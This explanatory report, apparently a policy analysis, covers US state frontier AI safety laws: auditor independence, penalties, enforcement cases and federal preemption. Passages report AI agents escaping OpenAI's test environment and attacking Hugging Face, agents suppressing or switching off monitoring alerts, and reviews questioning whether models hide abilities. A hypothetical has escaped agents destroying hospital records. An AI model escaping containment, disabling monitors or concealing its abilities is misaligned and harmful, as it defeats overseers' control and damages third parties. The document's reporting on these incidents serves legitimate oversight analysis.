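Some standards do exist, including accountants' general rules for checking matters other than financial statements. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. Both apply to ordinary users of AI as well as to developers, so they give little guidance on catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper that criticised system cards as vague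 about outside evaluators, is closer to what Illinois needs. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit, and the highest would require continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company.

The Illinois agency could help by publishing guidance on what an adequate audit includes, as the NYU Stern Center suggests. The guidance would not be binding, but a developer that ignored it would find it harder to defend a superficial audit.

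Wisor says people broadly expect developers to use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). These firms have the staff and procedures for a large audit but would need to bring in people who understand frontier models. Specialist evaluators such as METR have that knowledge but are small. A joint team seems most likely, and the competence rule allows it.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

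Public companies also pay the firms that audit their financial statements, so accountants have long dealt with the conflict of interest this creates. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for Enron. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and required them to change the partner in charge every five years. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and it created a public body to inspect auditors' work. Even under these rules, inspectors found in 2023 that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits examined, though inspectors choose many audits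 because they are riskier.

Illinois has no equivalent of most of these rules. Executives can choose the auditor and replace it after a critical report, the same partner can return every year, and nobody inspects the auditor's work.

It is also unclear whether the ban on financial interests covers other business between an auditor and the developer it audits. This will matter for the Big Four accounting firms, which are important customers of the AI industry. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to about 470,000 staff. On any ordinary reading, a firm that earns money by reselling a developer's product has a financial interest in that developer. This is less clear for a firm that only buys the product, even if it has built much of its business around it.

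The ban does not cover personal ties. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, who are generally considered conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. In Illinois, the auditor would have to disclose such a relationship in the report but could still do the audit. Strict rules on personal ties would be hard to apply in such a small field, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked together.

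The best evidence that the way auditors are paid affects their reports comes from pollution control. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published the results of a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

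AI developers differ from factories in Gujarat, and a Big Four firm has more reputation to lose than a small local auditor. But Illinois could adopt the same design fairly easily. The agency already collects fees from large developers to cover the cost of the act, so the legislature could let it assign auditors and pay them from a similar fund.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what outside reviewers can find. Unlike an Illinois auditor, METR examined whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right.

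Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, is low. The argument has eight main claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument for METR. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

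Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving auditors unredacted documents, as Illinois does. But the reviewers saw only the report, so they could not independently discover anything Anthropic had left out of it.

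Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. An Illinois developer would have less power over an audit report, because it must publish the report and can redact it only on grounds the act allows.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also gave them company computers and office space, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

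Access to extensive private data let METR question one of Anthropic's judgements. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

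The public could see less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to judge for themselves.

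The Illinois audit will probably have the same problem. Information that could speed up a competitor's work is often a trade secret, so a developer could lawfully remove it from both the public report and the copy it sends to the state. An auditor's finding that the developer broke its own rule on automated research might then appear without the supporting figures.

Outside criticism can still change what a company does. In May, METR (2026) published its judgement that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. It also published an updated review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Anthropic had agreed to this scrutiny voluntarily. A developer that hires an auditor only because Illinois law requires it may be slower to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the law does not oblige it to adopt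 any of them.

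## Regulators, penalties and enforcement so far

An auditor in Illinois can report that a company broke its own framework, but only the state's Attorney General can ask a court to penalise the company for it. California and New York also leave the main penalties to their attorneys general. The table draws on the enacted texts reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

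| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in charge | Cal OES receives reports; the Department of Technology reviews the definitions | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General |
| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney General only | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
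| Punishable breaches | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | The same four | The same four, and failing to have an independent audit |
| Fine for a missing or false ownership statement | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | General power to implement the act | No general power in the act |
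| Funding | State budget | Shares paid by large developers | Shares paid by large developers |

The penalty clauses provide only for monetary penalties. They do not expressly let a court order a company to run a test it skipped or to withdraw a model, so a state that wants such an order must rely on another law.

### What counts as a breach

The most important punishable breach is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The state has to show only that the framework required a step and the developer did not take it, not that the developer did anything dangerous. The developer's intentions don't matter, because the good-faith exemption applies only to statements. For example, a developer breaks its framework if it releases a model without a required test because the engineer who schedules the tests was ill.

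Unlike the Illinois audit, the penalty clauses make no allowance for substantial compliance, and they give companies no grace period to fix mistakes. But the amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could set a very small penalty for a late test, and an attorney general would have little reason to sue over such a violation.

The acts do not define what counts as a single violation. Suppose a framework requires a monthly check of the system that monitors a company's AI agents, and the company skips the check for a year. The company would call this one continuing failure, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in any of the three states. A prosecutor would count twelve failures, which would raise the maximum to $12 million in California and $34 million in New York or Illinois.

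The penalty clauses omit a few duties, including the yearly review of the framework. A company that skipped the review might still be liable for breaking its own framework, which has to describe how the company revisits it. The clauses also omit the duty to keep unredacted documents for five years, and there is no similar indirect route to liability for breaching it. This is a weakness, because a company that destroyed the original would also destroy the best evidence that it had redacted too much.

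New York's law also allows a developer to argue that another person or factor, such as a criminal who misused its model, was responsible for any harm. This should not excuse the developer for breaking its framework, since that violation does not require harm, but a court might treat the violation as less severe.

### Developers below the revenue threshold

The penalty clauses in all three acts cover only large frontier developers. If a start-up with $300 million in sales releases a frontier model and ignores its lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report, it breaks the law but owes no penalty under these acts.

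California has the best alternative in its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful practice, so the Attorney General could ask a court to order the start-up to publish its report and could seek up to $2,500 per violation. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under this law, but they cannot seek SB 53's own penalties.

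The start-up would object that the legislature deliberately exempted small developers and that the state should not pursue them under another law, but the state has the stronger argument because SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. In 2013 California's Supreme Court also let bank customers use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce federal disclosure rules, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the federal act.

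In New York, a general statute lets the Attorney General seek court orders and restitution when a business repeatedly breaks the law. Illinois's consumer fraud act covers deceptive statements to customers. Other states have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices act and common law, which apply regardless of a company's revenue or how much computing it used for training. Deception laws are less useful against a start-up that says nothing about an incident, because the state would first have to find a statement that was misleading in itself or because of what it left out.

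### New York's office and its counterparts

New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has experience turning broad duties into detailed requirements. Its 2017 cybersecurity rules require financial companies to appoint a security chief, certify their compliance every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The department can take away a bank's licence, but the RAISE Act gives it no comparable power over an AI developer.

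The office may write rules to implement the act "as needed". It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The act suggests three subjects: information about what happened after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols, and the delivery of frameworks to the office.

If the office wants to know more about outside testing, it could probably require developers to name their evaluators and state how many days each one had with the model, because this disclosure would add detail to an existing duty. A rule requiring every developer to hire an outside evaluator would be much riskier legally. In 2014, New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to legislators. A developer could make the same argument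 against mandatory outside testing, particularly since negotiators removed an audit requirement from the act.

A new disclosure rule would be enforceable, because the penalty clause covers any document that a developer must publish or transmit under the act, and a report required by a valid rule should qualify. Under the enacted text, the office cannot raise the maximum penalty or change the definitions itself and can only recommend changes to the legislature. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) nevertheless lists updating definitions among the office's tasks.

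Large developers pay the cost of administering the act, which the department divides among them in "pro rata shares". The act gives no formula for calculating the shares. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies qualified, the department might charge each company $1 million, or it might charge in proportion to revenue. The shares could be substantial at first because, as KPMG notes, only a few companies may meet the thresholds now.

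A large developer faces a fine of $1,000 a day if it operates a frontier model in New York without filing its ownership statement or fails to correct false information in the statement. The office can impose this fine itself after giving notice and holding a hearing. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, or about six and a half hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The Attorney General could separately seek up to $1 million, because the statement is also a document that the act requires the developer to transmit.

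The daily fine does not apply to late payment of the fee. New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* instead provides for "an amount equal to the assessments owed". KPMG reads the equivalent words in Illinois as letting the state recover the unpaid fee. On that reading, a company that pays late owes no more than one that pays on time. The words could also mean a penalty equal to the unpaid fee, in addition to the fee itself, which would give companies more reason to pay on time.

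Illinois copied New York's filing rule, fees and daily fine. Its emergency management agency sets the fees by estimating the current year's cost and adding any shortfall from earlier years. The agency also decides the statement's form and required contents, which gives it some room to ask for more about a company's ownership. It lacks New York's power to require new kinds of safety disclosure.

California's agencies have the least power. Cal OES runs the reporting system, but it can write regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. Neither charges developers a fee. If Cal OES found that developers were sending one-paragraph summaries of their internal risks, it could ask for longer ones, but it would have to persuade the legislature to require them.

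### A skipped test and a false statement

Suppose a large developer's framework requires an outside firm to try to break a model's safeguards before every release. In March 2028 the firm is busy until April, and the developer releases its new model without the test. A week later the chief executive, who knows the test was skipped, tells a newspaper that the developer followed every step of its framework.

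The company committed at least two violations. It broke its framework by skipping the test, and it made a materially false statement about its compliance. A prosecutor might find two more. If the transparency report implied that the outside test took place, the report was probably not compliant. If the chief executive repeated the claim in a second interview, that might be another false statement.

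| Violations | California | New York | Illinois | All three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Four | $4 million | $10 million | $10 million | $24 million |

The figures for New York and Illinois assume that the second violation counts as a later one. The company would argue that the higher limit applies only after a court has found a first violation. If a court agreed, two violations would cost at most $2 million in each state, or $6 million in all. If the company had released the model in 2027, Illinois could probably have penalised only the false statement, because the state's framework duty does not begin until 2028.

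The size of the company matters more than the date and the count. A $10 million penalty is 2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.02%, or less than two hours of revenue, for one with $50 billion. A $24 million penalty is 4.8% of the smaller company's annual revenue.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be €15 million as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar, because 3% of its revenue is $15 million. The three states' combined penalties could come close to that amount, or exceed it if the states proved four violations. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion, 150 times the American maximum for two violations.

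### Allegations and lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no attorney general appears to have sought a penalty under any of the three acts. Only California's act, SB 53, is in force. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has received a public allegation that OpenAI broke it. He has also sued OpenAI over a different matter, relying mainly on older law.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute is over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model without long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the relevant documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not rule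 out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known. If the allegations are true, the state could seek up to $1 million from OpenAI for breaking its framework and perhaps another $1 million for saying it had complied. The second violation would be difficult to prove, because OpenAI explained its interpretation at the time of the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called a violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

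The lawsuit concerns the AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. A group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's, complained first. In a letter of 4 August, they told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Iowa has no frontier AI law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta: We're Looking Very Closely at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that his team was examining Anthropic too. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena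 amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is widening an investigation of several developers.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A further allegation, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", resembles a claim that the company broke its framework, but the head of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

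The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the state is seeking restitution and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Under the older laws, the state also does not have to prove that the models passed the computing threshold or that anyone risked a catastrophe. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because violating it would be an unlawful business practice.

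The total penalty, at up to $2,500 per violation, depends on what a court counts as a violation. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had disclosed 27 of those incidents publicly. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the limit for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can instead count each misleading communication with the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of well over 200,000 violations.

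OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled out his company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The office disputes the last claim, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

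No court has ruled on these allegations. If the figure of more than 80 is right, it raises a question about SB 53's reporting duty. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If an agent did this by deception, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, that would have been a critical safety incident, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to Cal OES. Failure to report it would be punishable under SB 53 itself.

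### Whether small fines can deter

The penalties will rarely exceed what a company gains by breaking its framework. Suppose the new model in the earlier example brings in $1 million a day, and the outside test would have delayed its release by a month. Waiting would postpone about $30 million in sales. If the company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of paying the full $10 million for its two violations, the expected fine is $2 million. A cap based on revenue, as in the EU, would change this calculation for the largest companies, to which the current fines matter least.

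Bad publicity may hurt a developer more than the fine. A bank choosing an AI supplier would notice if one had lied about its safety tests, and some researchers would prefer to work elsewhere. OpenAI published a report on the July incident and began strengthening its safeguards months before California sued. But that incident had a victim and made headlines around the world, and a skipped test that harmed nobody would attract far less attention. Customers also often have few alternatives to the leading models.

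A small first case can also expose a company to a larger penalty later. Facebook paid nothing when it settled privacy charges with the Federal Trade Commission in 2011, but it accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. An attorney general could similarly settle a modest SB 53 case for a small payment and a binding promise to run certain tests.

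If a publicly traded developer lied about its safety practices and its share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for their losses under securities law. The acts do not count lost share value as property damage, but that exclusion applies only to the acts themselves and would not block a securities suit. A state's finding that the statement was false would help the shareholders prove their case.

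Victims of an accident could also use a developer's breach of its own framework as evidence, although the New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right to sue. Suppose a developer's agents escape and destroy a hospital's records, causing $40 million in damage. The developer's framework required constant monitoring, but the monitoring had been off for a week. The hospital could sue for negligence and use the published framework to show what precaution the developer had thought necessary.

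How much this would help is uncertain. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The developer would argue that SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that the hospital's $40 million loss is a different kind of harm. In New York, a company's breach of an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than ordinary care. The hospital would reply that the RAISE Act turned the rule into a legal duty. If the hospital won either argument, the developer could owe it $40 million, four times what the three states together could recover for two violations.

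## Other states, federal law and the prospect of a national standard

New York and Illinois largely copied California's act, so a developer that violates its framework can face penalties in all three states. Other legislatures have considered similar bills, and members of Congress want to replace the state laws with a federal law.

### Why later states copied the text

New York and Illinois had practical reasons to copy California's SB 53. Its wording had already survived industry lobbying and been accepted by a governor who had vetoed a stronger bill, and the largest developers had to comply with it anyway. CSIS points out that many of the same people also worked on the three states' texts. State lawmakers coordinated with one another, the same civil society groups took part, and the same few companies gave their views each time. The threshold of 10^26 operations came earlier, from an executive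 order that President Biden issued in 2023.

Copying saves developers a lot of work. In 2028 a large developer could meet most of its duties under the three acts with:

- one framework, written in the detail New York requires
- one transparency report per release, with the summaries also in a data file for Illinois
- one summary of internal-use risks every three months, sent to three agencies
- one report per critical safety incident, sent to every state within 72 hours

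The developer would still have to file ownership statements and pay fees in New York and Illinois, run the anonymous reporting channel that California and Illinois require, and hire the auditor that Illinois requires.

New York and Illinois also copied SB 53's defects, such as the rule that developers must report stolen model weights only if the theft causes injury. Three legislatures now have to fix that rule. If California alone fixed it, developers would have to classify incidents under two definitions.

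### What the companies and trade groups want

OpenAI wants the states to converge on a common baseline that Congress can later adopt. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company calls this "reverse federalism" and sees matching state laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard. Anthropic also supports a federal law, but in the meantime it wants each new state law to add stronger duties.

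If another state takes up a bill in 2027, OpenAI's approach would be for it to copy the existing text as closely as possible. Anthropic's would be for it to start from the Illinois act, including the audit, and add to it, for example with a lower compute threshold.

The cost of the second approach depends on what the states add. If one state requires more detail in the framework, a developer can write one longer framework and use it everywhere. But if five states each require a separate audit under their own rules, the developer may have to pay for five audits.

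OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions suit their own interests. A common legal text across states limits what any one state can demand of OpenAI. Anthropic already publishes more than the acts require, and stricter rules might hurt it less than its competitors. In practice the two companies have been closer than their strategies suggest, as both endorsed the Illinois act, which requires an audit, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

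Some trade groups oppose any state law on frontier AI. NetChoice, one of the three groups that opposed the Illinois bill, also supported a 2025 proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

### Bills in other states

No fourth state appears to have enacted a law of this kind by early December 2026. A map caption on MultiState's page lists New Jersey among the states with such laws, but the accompanying article correctly names Illinois as the third state to enact one.

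Massachusetts's S 2630 is nearly a copy of SB 53. According to CSIS, it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and would require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use them.

Michigan's HB 4668 departs further from the common text. It would require independent audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would also define covered models by cost, applying to any that took more than $5 million of computing to develop, if the developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. This test would probably cover the Claude models that fall below 10^26 operations, because training with anywhere near that much computing costs far more than $5 million. But developers would need one list of covered models for Michigan and another for everywhere else.

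In June, CSIS said both bills were at an early stage and Michigan's was "not close to final approval". Neither appears to have passed since. Both legislatures' two-year sessions end around the turn of the year, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in 2027.

Virginia has taken a smaller step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that this year the state enacted SB 384, which orders a study of how to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Earlier versions of the bill would have set up the licensing system itself.

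The three existing acts do not appear to have changed since Illinois passed its own. California is the most likely to amend its act first, given the Newsom administration's November recommendations. The new legislature convenes on 7 December, and any bill it passes next year will go to Newsom's successor, who takes office in January.

### Clauses that accept a federal standard

All three acts let a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer may follow instead of some or all of the state's requirements. Once a developer declares that it intends to do so, the state treats it as compliant as long as it meets the federal standard. A developer that falls short of that standard violates the state act.

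In California and New York, these clauses cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents. The federal rule must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own reporting duty. Under the New York State Senate text, a developer that uses this option must also send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the time of filing. California does not require this, so its officials could stop receiving reports.

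The clause in the Illinois General Assembly text covers the whole act but sets stricter conditions. The agency cannot designate a federal rule for any purpose unless the rule has equivalent incident reporting, addresses catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, and requires independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

It is less clear which state duties a developer could drop once Illinois accepted a federal rule. The state would treat the developer as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it met the federal standard. The developer might argue that it no longer had to pay state fees or run an anonymous channel for employees, even if the federal rule required neither. The state could reply that "to the extent" limits the exemption to matters the federal rule covers. That seems the better reading, since the clause is meant to avoid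 duplicate duties.

Because New York can designate federal guidance documents, its Attorney General could enforce a federal standard that the federal government had left optional. Suppose a federal agency asked developers, in voluntary guidance, to report incidents within 72 hours, and New York designated that guidance. A developer that chose to follow the guidance and then reported late would violate New York's act.

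### If Congress passed a disclosure law without audits

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Congress can specify in a law which state rules it preempts. If it does not, courts may still find a state rule preempted, for example because a company cannot obey both the state rule and federal law, or the state rule obstructs Congress's goals.

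Suppose that in 2027 Congress requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, but does not require audits. The law's effect would depend mainly on whether it also displaced state laws on frontier AI.

| Duty | State laws left in place | State frontier AI laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Federal law and all three states, probably with the same documents | Federal law only |
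| Incident reports in California | Cal OES may accept federal reporting instead | Federal law only |
| Incident reports in New York | The state's office may accept federal reporting, with copies | Federal law only |
| Incident reports in Illinois | A separate report to the state | Federal law only |
| Yearly audit in Illinois | Still required from 2028 | Nobody requires it |

In the first case, Illinois cannot accept even the federal incident reports, although they are as fast as its own, because the audit is missing. In the second, the equivalence clauses no longer matter, because Congress is not bound by the conditions Illinois sets for giving up its own rules voluntarily.

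A developer might argue that federal law preempted the Illinois audit requirement even if Congress had said nothing about state laws. The developer could easily obey both laws, so it would have to show that the audit obstructed a federal aim. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. The developer's argument would be stronger if Congress had considered audits and left them out to give developers similar freedom. If Congress had never dealt with audits, the Illinois requirement would probably survive.

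### What the president can do alone

An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one.

President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, works within that limit. According to CSIS, it sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlines possible restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". Agencies can restrict funding only where Congress has left them some discretion over it. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier AI acts.

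The federal government would need a legal ground to sue. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the state acts have little federal law to conflict with. The government or a company could instead argue that the acts burden interstate commerce, because a developer in Texas has to follow California's rules. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, which affected farmers in other states.

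Free speech may be a better ground for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other disputed categories of content. A developer could argue that the state is likewise making it give its opinions on catastrophic risk. California would answer that test results and safety procedures are facts about a product. xAI made a free speech argument in a December 2025 suit against a different California law, on training data disclosure. But Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed at least one of the frontier acts, so it would be awkward for them to sue. The New York and Illinois acts have severability clauses, so a court that struck down one duty could leave the rest in force.

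In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law that would preempt "cumbersome" state laws. The recommendations are a request to Congress and have no legal effect on the states.

The administration has been more willing to intervene over particular models. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April because of its hacking abilities, officials considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework that lets companies give the government early access to their models. None of the three states could accept this framework in place of incident reports, because it sets no standard for reporting incidents.

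On 12 June the government also used export controls to block non-citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The president can therefore restrict a model without a new law from Congress, at least where an existing statute allows it. But restricting a company's products does not affect whether the company must publish a framework in California.

### The bills in Congress

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, members of Congress have mostly tried to combine preemption with federal safety duties.

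| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced in the House | No published text by mid-September |
| Federal role | Licenses auditors; voluntary model testing | Can restrict a model in an emergency | Could block unsafe models |
| Audits | Every six months | Yes | Who runs safety tests is in dispute |
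| State laws | Displaces laws on AI model development for three years | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk from frontier AI | Would override state AI laws |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft. It borrows most of the states' structure, with some important changes. Developers would have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, which would close the largest gap in the state definitions. But the draft leaves out the states' deception clause. Its auditors would also judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, while the Illinois auditor checks only compliance.

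The draft's preemption clause applies to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not to general laws or laws on what happens after a model is deployed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum both identify the three frontier acts as laws the clause could displace. Summaries of the risks from internal use seem to concern development. A transparency report is harder to classify, because a developer must publish it by the time of release but much of it describes earlier tests. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would have a good chance of continuing because it relies on general laws, but a court would have to decide how far its claims about unsafe testing amount to regulating development.

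Even without its preemption clause, the draft would not meet Illinois's conditions for accepting a federal law. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while Illinois gives them three, so the reporting rules are hardly equivalent. California also allows 15 days, so it could accept the draft more easily.

Critics thought the draft gave up too much state law for too little federal protection. One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

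Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an emergency power that no state has. Federal officials could order restrictions on a frontier model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

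According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. If "new" means duties that states create after the federal law passes, the three acts would remain in force, but other states could not pass similar ones and California could not extend its incident reporting. If it means any duty beyond those in the federal law, much of the existing acts could be preempted too. A court would interpret the text of the bill rather than the summary.

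Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", as quoted in Capitol Releases. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. This would restore something like the limit on risky releases that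 New York abandoned, but at the federal level.

### One national rule or several state laws

The usual argument for a national rule is that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of state laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent such a patchwork. The Illinois legislature applied the same reasoning within the state by forbidding cities to regulate frontier models.

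This argument is currently weak for frontier developers, because one set of documents can meet most of the three acts' requirements and the heaviest duties apply only to large companies. It will become stronger if states adopt different definitions, as Michigan's bill does, or each require a separate audit.

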